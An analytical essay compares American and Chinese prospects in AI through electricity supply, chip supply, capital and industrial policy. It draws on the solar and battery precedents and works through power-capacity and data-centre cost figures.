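The new law largely kept the tax credit for making solar and battery components, but battery investment still weakened. Almost all the cancellations were in the industry that had lost the most demand, which suggests that factory subsidies do little when companies doubt they will find buyers.

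Weak demand was only one of the causes. The same law ended a federal loan programme that had financed large car and battery plants, and it denied the tax credit to manufacturers that used too many Chinese components. Cancellations had already overtaken new announcements in the second quarter of 2025, before the law passed. Companies may have seen the changes coming or been reacting to tariffs and slower sales.

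*Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that local-content rules for American electric-car subsidies quadruple the growth of American battery-cell factories. The rules also raise costs and reduce the number of buyers who claim the subsidy, which cancels more than half of the increase in electric-car use that an unconditional subsidy would bring. China's battery list involved a similar trade-off, but China kept it in place for four years while demand continued to grow.

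Chinese manufacturers also faced some swings in demand. European orders dropped, feed-in tariffs gave way to auctions, and subsidies for electric cars ended. But the government usually had a replacement ready, and it withdrew the most expensive support after costs had come down. The United States withdrew support while many of its factories were still under construction.

Guaranteed demand can also lead to waste. In 2022 China required new wind and solar projects to include energy storage, and companies announced a record $86 billion of investment in battery factories that year. Many developers bought low-quality batteries to satisfy the rule and then hardly used them. The government dropped the requirement in February 2025. Demand seems to have helped most when buyers had a reason to care about price and quality.

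### The conditions behind China's result

The table lists the conditions that China's success in solar panels and batteries appears to have depended on, with a question to check whether each holds for AI. The conditions come only from industries that succeeded, so meeting them all would not guarantee success. Researchers have measured the effects of learning and timing, but the evidence for most of the other conditions comes only from the history of the two industries.

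| Condition | Evidence from solar panels and batteries | Question to ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Latecomers could obtain the technology | Chinese solar companies licensed foreign technology and worked with foreign researchers | Can a country that is behind buy or license the best chips, chipmaking machines and models? |
| Rival products were close substitutes | Panel makers settled on one main design and competed on price | Do customers change AI provider when a rival is slightly cheaper? |
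| Experience lowered costs | Battery costs fell by 7.5% to 9.2% per doubling, with other causes removed | How far do unit costs fall per doubling, leaving aside cheaper chips and thinner margins? |
| Support came early | A five-year delay would have made China's battery list a net loss | Are costs still falling quickly enough for early spending to bring a lasting advantage? |
| Demand lasted longer than construction | China replaced lost demand, while American companies cancelled plants when support ended | Will customers pay enough to cover costs once investors stop subsidising use? |
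| Domestic companies covered the whole supply chain | China makes polysilicon, wafers, cells and modules, and refines battery minerals | Which parts of AI infrastructure can each country not make for itself? |
| Investors tolerated low returns | State banks and local governments kept funding new capacity | Who would keep paying if profits disappeared, and for how long? |
| Foreign markets stayed open long enough | European buyers supported early solar factories, although batteries relied mainly on Chinese buyers | Will other countries let their companies and governments depend on foreign AI? |

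## Four conclusions people draw from the comparison

People who compare the two build-outs mostly reach one of four conclusions. Some expect electricity supply to decide the AI contest, which would favour China. Some expect AI to follow the path of solar panels, which Americans invented and China made cheap. Others think America's chips and capital matter more than China's power stations. And some deny that the two countries are competing for the same thing.

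Only the solar argument depends on China's record in panels and batteries being a good precedent for AI. People can hold several of these views at once, and Dan Wang (2025) accepts parts of at least three in *2025 letter*, his yearly essay on technology and China.

### Electricity will decide the contest

OpenAI did the most to popularize this argument. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) used the phrase "electron gap" for China's lead over the United States in adding electricity supply. A month later, Christopher Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, made the case to the White House's science and technology office.

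The argument assumes that a country's AI output depends on how many chips it can run. On this view, American companies can get the chips but will soon lack the power to run them, while China is adding power quickly enough to avoid that problem. China will therefore be able to keep expanding when America cannot. Electricity is becoming America's binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input would add little to output.

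Lehane's main evidence is that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. He asked the US government to aim for 100 gigawatts a year, about twice the American figure for 2024. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity*, a public version of the same case, calls electrons "the new oil".

Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds large data centres, makes the simplest argument for this conclusion. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply was growing by a few percent a year. If both trends continue, chips will eventually need more electricity than is available, however little they used at the start. Musk expected companies to be making "more chips than we can turn on" very soon, perhaps within the year, everywhere except China. Some of his figures are unreliable. For example,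 he said that China installs more than 1,000 gigawatts of solar power a year, which is over twice Lehane's total for new Chinese power plants of every kind in 2024.

Eric Schmidt (2025), a former chief executive of Google, told Congress that power would become the "Achilles heel" of America's AI ambitions without a much larger and more modern energy system. In spoken testimony reported by Futurism, he cited projections that the industry would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030.

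In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, the economist Andy Xie (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different premises. Xie thinks AI models are becoming interchangeable, like steel or aluminium, so customers will choose between them on price. Xie says electricity is the main cost of running a model, so the contest will depend on who has cheap and reliable power. Solar power in China cost about two US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Sending it from the western deserts to the eastern cities can double the price, so Xie would put the data centres next to the solar farms.

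Lehane and Musk worry about the quantity of electricity, while Xie writes about its price. America could have plenty of power and still pay more for it than China does. If customers will pay extra for a better model, Xie's argument fails, but Lehane and Musk's concern about quantity remains.

*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports Musk's prediction that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. China's current five-year plan aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, or 300 gigawatts a year, which is three times the rate Lehane wants for America. If the argument is right, by 2030 American companies should own many advanced chips that they cannot power, and China's share of the world's compute should be much larger than it is now. If Xie is right, the cheapest AI services should also come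 from wherever power is cheapest.

The American businesspeople who make this case want things from the government. In his letter, Lehane asks for faster environmental permits and grid connections, tax credits for data centres and AI servers, grants and loans for manufacturers, and a national reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials. Schmidt asked for federal investment in the grid and in fusion power. Musk objected to the tariffs that make solar panels expensive in America, and Fortune cites reports that Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of solar equipment from Chinese suppliers.

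Chinese state media like the argument for a different reason. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, calls electricity Washington's "shortest stave", after the shortest plank in a barrel, which limits how much water the barrel can hold.

### AI will follow the path of solar panels

On this view, new technologies tend to follow the same sequence. Researchers in America or Europe develop a technology, and once it works, Chinese governments and companies invest heavily and build more capacity than the market can absorb. The price war that follows ruins many producers and leaves the survivors with costs too low for foreign rivals to match. By this reasoning, AI has entered the same sequence and will end up as another cheap Chinese export.

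Dan Wang concludes from the solar industry's move from America to Germany and then to China that when a country stops manufacturing, it loses product improvements as well as factories. He rejects the common idea that the West innovates while China merely scales up, because workers who make a product every day also find ways to improve it.

In 2023 Wang said on a New York Times podcast that the same thing could happen in other industries unless America trained a larger manufacturing workforce. Domino Theory, a news site, applied that warning to AI and combined it with an argument by Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China. Lee expected AI to move from discovery, when top researchers matter most, to implementation, when he thought China's data, fiercely competitive entrepreneurs and supportive government would count for more.

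Wang is more guarded about AI than about manufacturing. In the 2025 letter, Wang warns that China might do better "when compute is no longer the main bottleneck", which implies that it still is.

Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the fullest account of how AI could repeat what happened in solar. Wang first notes that foreign and private investors pulled back from Chinese start-ups after 2018, and that by 2024 state-owned capital supplied 82% of new contributions to venture funds. Much of the state's money goes through government guidance funds, which invest in industries that Beijing wants to promote. These funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) of commitments by the end of 2024. Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of their capital went to AI-related companies.

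The funds officially invest for 15 to 20 years. National managers pass the money to regional funds, which pass it on to private ones. But local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move, so they back whatever Beijing has just named as a priority. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. More than 150 companies began making humanoid robots within two years of the government's first guidelines for the industry.

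The outcome is involution (*neijuan*), the Chinese term for competition so intense that firms add effort and capacity while returns shrink. Leia Wang reports that the price of using Chinese AI models through their developers' online services fell by more than 90%. Investors lose money, but low prices spread the technology through the economy and push companies to look for customers abroad. The same happened with electric vehicles. About 500 Chinese ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, roughly 400 of them later closed, and the survivors became very hard to compete with overseas.

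This is more than an analogy because China's overcapacity in solar panels and electric cars came from how the country funds companies and promotes officials, and those arrangements are still in place. Even so, Leia Wang says only that AI could develop in this way if Beijing keeps treating it as it treated electric cars, and acknowledges that AI exports are still far smaller.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes another route to the same result, beginning with a crash in America. Short of money, American AI companies would raise prices and turn to defence contracts. Chinese companies, which rely less on excited investors, would then sell cheap models to the customers the Americans had abandoned, particularly in developing countries. As governments and businesses built these models into their systems, switching would become expensive. The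 paper's precedents include solar power and electric vehicles.

Part of that scenario now looks wrong. Chatham House thought language models were reaching a plateau, but they have kept improving quickly. It also wrote that a bubble might burst in 2026, but the big American companies planned to spend far more that year. Still, the argument depends only on funding collapsing, which could happen even while the technology improves.

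People who hold this view would expect that by about 2030, Chinese models will be the usual choice in much of the developing world, profit margins will be thin everywhere, and most of today's Chinese AI companies will have closed or merged. Dan Wang expects China's technological successes to continue for another decade. But he also names aviation and semiconductors as fields where China is still substantially behind, and AI depends on semiconductors.

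### America's chips and capital outweigh China's power

Many people accept that China has far more electricity and still expect America to stay ahead in AI. They reason that the quality of a country's AI depends mainly on its compute, and that a shortage of chips, not of power, limits China's compute. In their view, China cannot make enough advanced chips this decade, and it cannot buy enough while America maintains its export controls (government limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad). Building more Chinese power stations would therefore add little to Chinese AI.

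*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14%. China probably made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as America did that year, and the paper projects 1% to 2% for 2026. The most direct reply to the electricity argument is that China already has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly produce, so more power would not help it.

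They do see power as a problem for America. In their financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre, opening a year late costs about $550 million over the centre's life, while doubling electricity prices costs $441 million. They conclude that companies should care more about how soon they can get power than about its price, which contradicts Xie. They also call America's lead fragile. Adding a year to American construction times drops the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries in the model, which does not include China.

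Scott Alexander makes a similar case in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He divides the contest into compute, models and applications. America has about ten times China's compute, which he considers equivalent to a lead of one or two years. America also leads in models, because they depend mostly on compute. He thinks China is most likely to win in applications, such as robots, drones and factory systems.

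Alexander mainly argues that safety rules would barely affect the contest. If they added 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, a tenfold advantage would become a 9.8-fold one. Decisions about chip sales matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that to ten times, and allowing direct sales of advanced chips would cut it to about two.

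So the argument depends on a policy that Washington can change and has partly changed. In December 2025, Chatham House reported that President Trump would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, one of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". Others would say it also lags on capital. A July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global treats America's much higher spending on AI as a danger to China.

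The argument depends on spillovers, the benefits or harms that an investment brings to others who did not pay for it. Internet platforms could serve another user at almost no cost, and each new user made them more valuable to the rest. AI companies, by contrast, pay for chips and power every time someone uses a model, and their customers can leave. Much of AI's value therefore goes to the wider economy instead of to the companies that build it, so private investors alone would build too little.

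In America, excited stock-market investors make up for this by funding projects that cautious ones would refuse. China has weaker markets, a long property slump, limited access to advanced chips, and cheap labour that makes automation less urgent. The commentary concludes that America risks overinvestment and a crash, while China risks building too little and falling permanently behind. It recommends that China use state funds and bank credit to catch up, and accepts that some of the money would be wasted. People who cite the solar precedent usually warn of nearly the opposite, Chinese overcapacity.

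Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage some time in the 2030s. So America should still have the best models and several times China's compute in 2030, provided that export controls hold and American data centres keep opening on time. But China could lead in robots and factory automation.

### The two countries are pursuing different goals

The other three arguments assume a contest that somebody can win. Critics of that assumption say the leading American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, while Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI across the economy. They also say that no single breakthrough would give its owner a permanent advantage. If both points are right, no one measure, whether chips, gigawatts or test scores, can show which country is ahead.

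Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of Congress that China is running "several different AI races". Its companies concentrate on making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and building AI into physical products. To win users, many release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan concedes that America would have "the decisive advantage" if compute and AGI were all that mattered.

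Other accounts support Chan's description of Chinese policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that a Chinese expert told a meeting in Tokyo that some people in China are interested in AGI, but the idea does not drive Communist Party policy or most investment. The in-text evidence does not include a quotation from an official plan. The Wire China found no sign of a crash programme to build AGI, though Chan does see one for making chips.

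Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society, goes further and distinguishes four kinds of competition:

- In a simple race, whoever reaches a fixed point first wins.
- In an arms race, each side tries to keep its technology secret and deny it to the other.
- In an innovation race, many competitors keep inventing and several can profit.
- In a platform race, the winners are those whose systems other people build on, and the contest has no end.

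Graylin thinks America is spending as if it were in a simple race and an arms race, while China is increasingly competing on innovation and platforms. The American approach makes sense only if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, which Graylin doubts. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and software is harder to guard than fissile material. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, much less than Alexander's estimate of one or two years.

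Graylin compares the choice facing both governments to the stag hunt from game theory. Two hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone, which lasts a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so each does best by doing whatever the other does. In Graylin's version, the stag is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and the hares are everyday uses of AI. America is hunting the stag alone while China collects hares. Graylin thinks both countries should focus on everyday uses for now and pursue superintelligence together once they understand the dangers better.

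This view is weakest in explaining why China's priorities differ. Chan attributes them partly to Beijing's policy and partly to a lack of chips and capital. A company without the chips or money to build the largest models has to look for savings, whatever it would prefer to build, and Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. Alexander agrees that China's leaders care more about applications than superintelligence, but calls this a strategy for winning the same contest from behind. If Chinese companies began to behave like American ones once they had more chips, that would show that their priorities had differed mostly because their resources were limited.

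Graylin and Chan do not say when their view should prove right, but it implies that nobody will be able to name a winner in 2030. America would probably have the most capable models and the most revenue, and China the most widely copied open-weight models and the most AI in its factories, but neither country's lead would have done much to decide the race.

### Five disputed questions

The four views differ on five questions of fact. The table gives each view's answer, or the answer that its reasoning implies.

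| Question | Electricity decides | AI follows solar | Chips and capital decide | Different goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which input is scarce? | Electricity, in America | Compute for now, and later foreign customers for China's surplus | Chips in China, and quick access to power in America | Chips and capital in China, which push its companies towards efficiency |
| Will AI become a commodity? | Yes in the version about price; the version about quantity does not need it | Yes | Not at the frontier, where more compute buys better models | Largely, so using AI well matters more than having the best model |
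| Who bears the losses if companies build too much? | No answer, since the fear is of building too little power | Chinese investors and founders, or American investors after a crash | American shareholders, while the wider economy keeps the benefits | Americans, if superintelligence arrives late or brings no lasting lead |
| Who can cut off whom? | China, which supplies grid equipment and raw materials | Other countries, by closing their markets to Chinese AI | America, through export controls on chips | Neither for long, because controls speed up Chinese substitutes |
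| Does rival spending form a race? | Yes | Yes, but for customers and over many years | Yes, and a lead of a year or two matters | Not a single race with a finishing line |

The electricity argument and the chip argument could both be right, with America short of power and China short of chips. The question would then be which shortage ends sooner. American companies need grid connections, transformers and turbines, and China needs chipmaking machines that it cannot yet buy or build.

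Xie, Leia Wang and Graylin all expect AI to become a commodity, or close to one. Buyers of a commodity do not care who made it, so this would hurt companies that charge high prices for the best model. It would not automatically favour China, because running a cheap model for a billion people also takes many chips.

On losses, Chatham House and the Caixin Global commentary imagine a similar American crash but worry about different countries. Chatham House expects the crash to help China win foreign markets. The commentary says the boom before the crash is useful because it funds technology that private investors would otherwise neglect. Much depends on how long the data centres and chips stay useful after their first owners lose money on them.

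Graylin and Chan think export controls have pushed China to develop its own chips faster. Alexander replies that China would have done so anyway because it dislikes depending on foreigners, so selling it chips would only help it in the meantime. Leia Wang suggests that governments worried about Chinese AI should restrict its access to their markets, since Chinese companies with surplus capacity need foreign buyers.

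Whether the spending amounts to a race depends on what each side could gain by being first. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen compares AI with nuclear weapons. Getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second or third made much difference during the Cold War. Roggeveen therefore thinks the answer depends on how powerful AI becomes and on whether America and China are in a fight for survival or a long rivalry. Graylin's stag hunt assumes that America cannot catch the stag alone, which believers in a decisive lead deny.

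It is also unclear whether the companies are responding to China at all, since they might spend as much to beat one another. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the idea of a contest with China. In a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025, for example, the head of Scale AI told President Trump that America "must win the AI war".

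## Whether electricity or chips limits AI growth

Electricity and chips both limit AI, but China has a much greater shortage of chips, while America has more trouble getting power. China's lead in electricity matters less for AI than the usual figures suggest, because much of its new capacity produces far less on average than its rated maximum, and a data centre can use only the power that reaches its site.

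### The size of China's power lead

China generated 10,575 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Yew and Wen put that at 2.4 times the American total. China's generating capacity grew by about 540 gigawatts, or 16.1%, to 3,891 gigawatts. Solar accounted for 315 gigawatts of the increase and wind for 119, both records, as pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) reported from the energy regulator's data.

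The United States added 53 gigawatts of power capacity, its most since 2002, according to the Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). But 15 of those gigawatts were batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. The total excludes rooftop panels and other small solar systems, which added about 6 gigawatts, according to North American Clean Energy (2026).

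Solar and wind made up 47.3% of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of the year's output, according to the State Council of China (2026). Dividing China's solar output by its average solar capacity during the year gives a capacity factor of about 13%, and the same calculation for wind gives 22%. Both are low partly because operators switch off panels or turbines when the grid cannot take their power (curtailment). For the United States, the table uses assumed capacity factors of 25% for solar and 35% for wind, because American solar and wind farms generally produce more from each gigawatt.

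| Added in 2025 | China, capacity | China, average output | US, capacity | US, average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, including rooftops | 315 GW | 40 GW | 33 GW | 8 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 26 GW | 6 GW | 2 GW |
| All other plants, without batteries | 105 GW | depends on demand | about 5 GW | depends on demand |

By capacity, China's new solar and wind was 11 times America's. By expected output, it was a little over six times.

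China's plan to add 1,500 gigawatts by 2030 would require a slower pace of building than in 2025, and the slowdown has already begun. Capacity rose by about 150 gigawatts in the first six months of 2026, reaching 4,040 gigawatts in June, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). Early forecasts of solar additions for all of 2026 ranged from about 185 to 275 gigawatts.

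Even at the slower rate, data centres are a small part of Chinese demand. The IEA forecasts 39 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in China by 2030, or about 8 a year. China's total electricity output grew by 4.8% in 2025, equal to 55 gigawatts running all year. If output keeps growing by that much, data centres would take about a seventh of the increase. For America, the IEA's forecast means nearly 10 gigawatts a year, about as much as all the solar and wind power the country added in 2025 will produce. Demand from homes, factories and electric cars is growing too.

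Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, cites a more lopsided estimate from the Australian bank Macquarie in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. By 2030, Macquarie estimates, China's AI will need power equal to 1% to 5% of what the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50% to 70% for America. Macquarie seems to count capacity, which makes China look better supplied than it is because so much of its new capacity is solar, but correcting for that would still leave a large gap.

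China also has spare capacity in its existing plants. Its coal, gas and other thermal plants ran at about 48% of their maximum in 2025. Raising that to 60% would burn more fuel but supply roughly another 180 gigawatts on average, several times the expected growth in data centres' demand. The country's record demand, set in July 2026, was 1,551 gigawatts. Its thermal, hydroelectric and nuclear plants have a combined capacity of about 2,050 gigawatts, so in principle they could have met that peak without any wind or solar power, if few were out of service.

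### Why a national surplus is not power at a data centre

Data centres run day and night, so grid operators need to know how much power they can rely on when demand peaks. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, written mostly with data from 2024 and early 2025, uses the ratings of PJM, the largest American grid, which credits nuclear plants with 95% of their capacity, gas plants with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. By those ratings, the large solar, wind and gas plants that America added in 2025 can reliably support 9 or 10 gigawatts of demand, and the batteries added that year can support some more. Data centres alone could add that much demand each year. That would leave nothing to replace old plants as they close, so CSIS expects the recent delays in closing coal plants to help.

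The power also has to be in the right region, and getting it to a site is slow. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) lists the main delays. Utilities usually take four to six years to approve a new power plant's connection to the grid. Since 2005, new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average. American manufacturers need about three years to deliver transformers and circuit breakers, and the country imports many of these parts. Anthropic develops AI models and was asking for faster permits, so it had reason to stress the delays, but most of these figures come from outside studies.

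Data centres, like power plants, must wait to connect to the grid. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, CSIS found waits of up to seven years. Developers also need most approvals before they start construction, which can take another two years for a gigawatt-scale site. Anthropic therefore calculated that a site meant to open in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026. Chinese regulators typically issue construction permits in three to six months, partly because their standards are looser.

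A developer can avoid waiting for a grid connection by building its own gas plant, but it then has to wait for turbines. Although a gas plant can take as little as a year to build, the three big turbine manufacturers had filled their order books past 2028 when CSIS wrote. CSIS expected a developer that ordered turbines then to open its plant in 2030 or later.

The amount of power a single customer wants adds to the difficulty. An article by Weijin Research, translated by Rui Ma, quotes the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, as saying that supplying one gigawatt to a customer is manageable but supplying five takes "a lot of work". The highest-capacity American power lines carry only six or seven gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for customers who might disappear if AI spending collapses.

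Local opposition has also blocked or delayed more than $60 billion of American data-centre projects, according to *The Real AI Bottleneck*, a newsletter article. That figure is weakly sourced and equals only about a month of the four big companies' capital spending, but opposition could grow if households blame data centres for their electricity bills. The evidence on bills is mixed. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, states with many data centres often had smaller electricity price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But in early 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres.

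### What a one-gigawatt data centre costs

If cheap power decides the contest, electricity should be a large part of the cost of running AI. An example with round numbers can test this.

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Electricity costs 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour in subsidised Chinese computing hubs and an average of 9.1 cents for American industry, according to the Weijin article. OpenAI's Stargate project has a budget of $500 billion and should exceed nine gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. These figures suggest that building a site costs over $50 billion per gigawatt.

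The example assumes spending of $50 billion, with $35 billion going on chips and other computing equipment that last five years and $15 billion on buildings, cooling and electrical gear that last fifteen. It leaves out interest, staff and repairs.

| Yearly cost | Power at 5.6 cents | Power at 9.1 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $7.0bn | $7.0bn |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical gear | $1.0bn | $1.0bn |
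| Electricity | $0.5bn | $0.8bn |
| Total | $8.5bn | $8.8bn |
| Electricity as a share of the total | 6% | 9% |

Cheaper Chinese power saves about $310 million a year, or 3.5% of the total. If the computing equipment lasted ten years instead of five, the saving would be only about 6%. A finished site that stands without power for one month wastes about $670 million of the useful life of its equipment and buildings, more than twice that annual saving of $310 million. Companies therefore have good reason to care more about when power arrives than about what it costs, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues also found with a more detailed model.

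This contradicts Andy Xie's claim that electricity is the main cost of running a model. His claim would be closer to the truth if chips became so plentiful that their owners would accept any price above running costs, because the money for the chips would already be spent and electricity would be most of the remaining cost. The market is not close to that point while customers are still competing for chips.

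The example doesn't answer Musk and Lehane's argument, though. If a company can't get electricity at all, it doesn't help that electricity would be a small part of the total cost.

### Whether America's power problem is overstated

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", and Ostrovsky's July 2026 guide concludes that American supply will "probably" keep up. As the example above shows, energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company willing to buy the chips will also pay for expensive ways to power them. American electricity generation stayed flat for decades mostly because demand did, and Ostrovsky sees no reason why supply couldn't grow again.

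On-site gas is the quickest of these options. Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing rented portable gas turbines, whose electricity costs far more than power from a large plant. Even if on-site power cost three times the American average, the extra cost for a one-gigawatt site would be only about $1.6 billion a year, compared with the $8 billion wasted by leaving its equipment idle for that year.

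Turbines can also harm people who live near them. After xAI installed its turbines in Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

Bigger companies are combining power sources. Meta plans two gas plants for a two-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana and is buying 1.5 gigawatts of solar power. The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, combines on-site gas with solar farms and batteries elsewhere on the Texas grid.

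Batteries become more worthwhile as solar power makes midday electricity cheaper. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 to almost 30 gigawatts between late 2020 and September 2025. Over those years, the price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% of the price in the most expensive hour to 39%, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Batteries can charge at midday and supply a data centre in the evening. Assuming storage costs $100 per kilowatt-hour, four hours of backup for a one-gigawatt site would cost $400 million, less than 1% of the price of the site. Sixteen hours would cost $1.6 billion but would not last through a cloudy week.

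The cheapest option may be for data centres to use less power for a few hours a year. Utilities build grids to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so the American grid has spare capacity most of the time, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out. Coal plants, for example, ran at only 42% of their capacity in 2023, down from 61% in 2014.

Ostrovsky reports that the grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25% at peak times. That is equal to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, which would waste about $20 million of equipment time in the one-gigawatt example. Ostrovsky concedes that data centres would already do this if it were easy. Switching thousands of linked chips on and off during training is hard, and the plan also depends on utilities offering earlier connections in return.

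The best reply to Epoch AI is that money can't buy equipment that nobody has made yet. If turbine makers have sold every turbine they can build until 2028, a rich buyer can take someone else's place in the queue, but the country gets no more power. CSIS makes this case, calling electricity the binding constraint and reporting that the largest companies could not get enough power for the chips they already had. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said much the same in late 2025. Another CSIS paper, *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, says power now matters more than chips in determining how fast companies can add compute. Stargate also shows how far construction can trail plans, with only 0.3 of its nine planned gigawatts working in April 2026.

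The evidence so far favours Epoch AI on the national total and CSIS on particular sites. Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would be hard to explain if a lack of power had stopped the biggest projects. American developers also planned to add 86 gigawatts of power capacity in 2026, including 43 of solar and 24 of batteries. But only 6.3 gigawatts were gas, and developers often fall short of such plans.

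Supplying enough electricity will get harder over the next few years. If current trends continue, Ostrovsky expects American AI data centres to need 100 gigawatts by 2030, not far below the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. One 140-megawatt project took only 122 days, but America would need to finish more than a hundred projects of that size every year to meet the demand.

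### China's supply of chips

China's position is nearly the reverse. When Rui Ma toured the country's AI centres in 2025, people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025), but chip supply was still a problem.

China's factories made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, 10.9% more than in 2024, but that total counts a simple washing-machine chip the same as an advanced processor. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's output of AI chips was at most a few percent of America's. Its share of the world's compute is well above its share of production because it also has imported chips, smuggled chips and stocks from before American export controls. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts China's share of compute at about 15%, close to Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figure for computing clusters.

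China's AI chips need little electricity by Chinese standards. The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If China had 15% of the world's compute and its chips were as efficient as everyone else's, they would need 4.5 gigawatts. If all of them were as inefficient as Huawei's, they would need at most about 10 gigawatts. The solar and wind farms that China built in 2025 will produce 67 gigawatts on average, so one or two months of that construction would have powered every AI chip in the country.

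Power will not limit Chinese AI until the supply of chips grows several times over. This is strong evidence against the electricity argument as a forecast for the next few years, but weaker evidence about the 2030s. If Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips in large numbers, China will already have the electricity to run them, while American companies would still have to wait for power.

Chinese chipmakers are trying to get there. Huawei showed larger systems in late 2025 that it says exceed Nvidia's in total computing power and memory, though it did not disclose how much energy they use. Several smaller chip companies were raising money on the stock market, and the government was encouraging data centres, especially state-owned ones, to buy Chinese chips. Demand is not the problem. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, processed 30 trillion tokens a day in September 2025, up from 16.4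 trillion in May. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.)

Chips are scarce in America too, though less so. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply (*Our latest work*). In a study of how large a government-led American AI project could be, it concluded that power would not be a bottleneck compared with chips "for a while". So even in America, an extra gigawatt helps a company only if it can also get the chips to use it.

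### How far cheap power offsets inefficient chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 shows how a country with plenty of power can work around weaker chips. It links enough chips to deliver about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a leading system when CloudMatrix launched, but it uses 3.9 times as much electricity. It therefore needs about 2.3 times as much energy for each calculation.

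China's cheaper power offsets some of this. At the prices in the Weijin article, Chinese electricity costs 62% as much as American. Each calculation uses 2.3 times as much electricity in China, so the electricity for it costs around 40% more (0.62 × 2.3 ≈ 1.4). The article says in one place that China spends about 140% more, apparently confusing 140% of the American cost with 140% above it. The Chinese price would have to fall below 4 cents to break even with American power at 9.1 cents.

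The 5.6-cent price is a doubtful guide to what most Chinese data centres pay. It applies to centres that use Chinese chips in western hubs and receive a subsidy. The Weijin article also says that a mainstream Chinese cloud company pays 8 to 9 billion yuan a year to power a one-gigawatt data centre. That is about 13 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour if the site uses one gigawatt in total, or 10 to 11 cents if cooling and other equipment use another 30%. Both ranges are above the American average.

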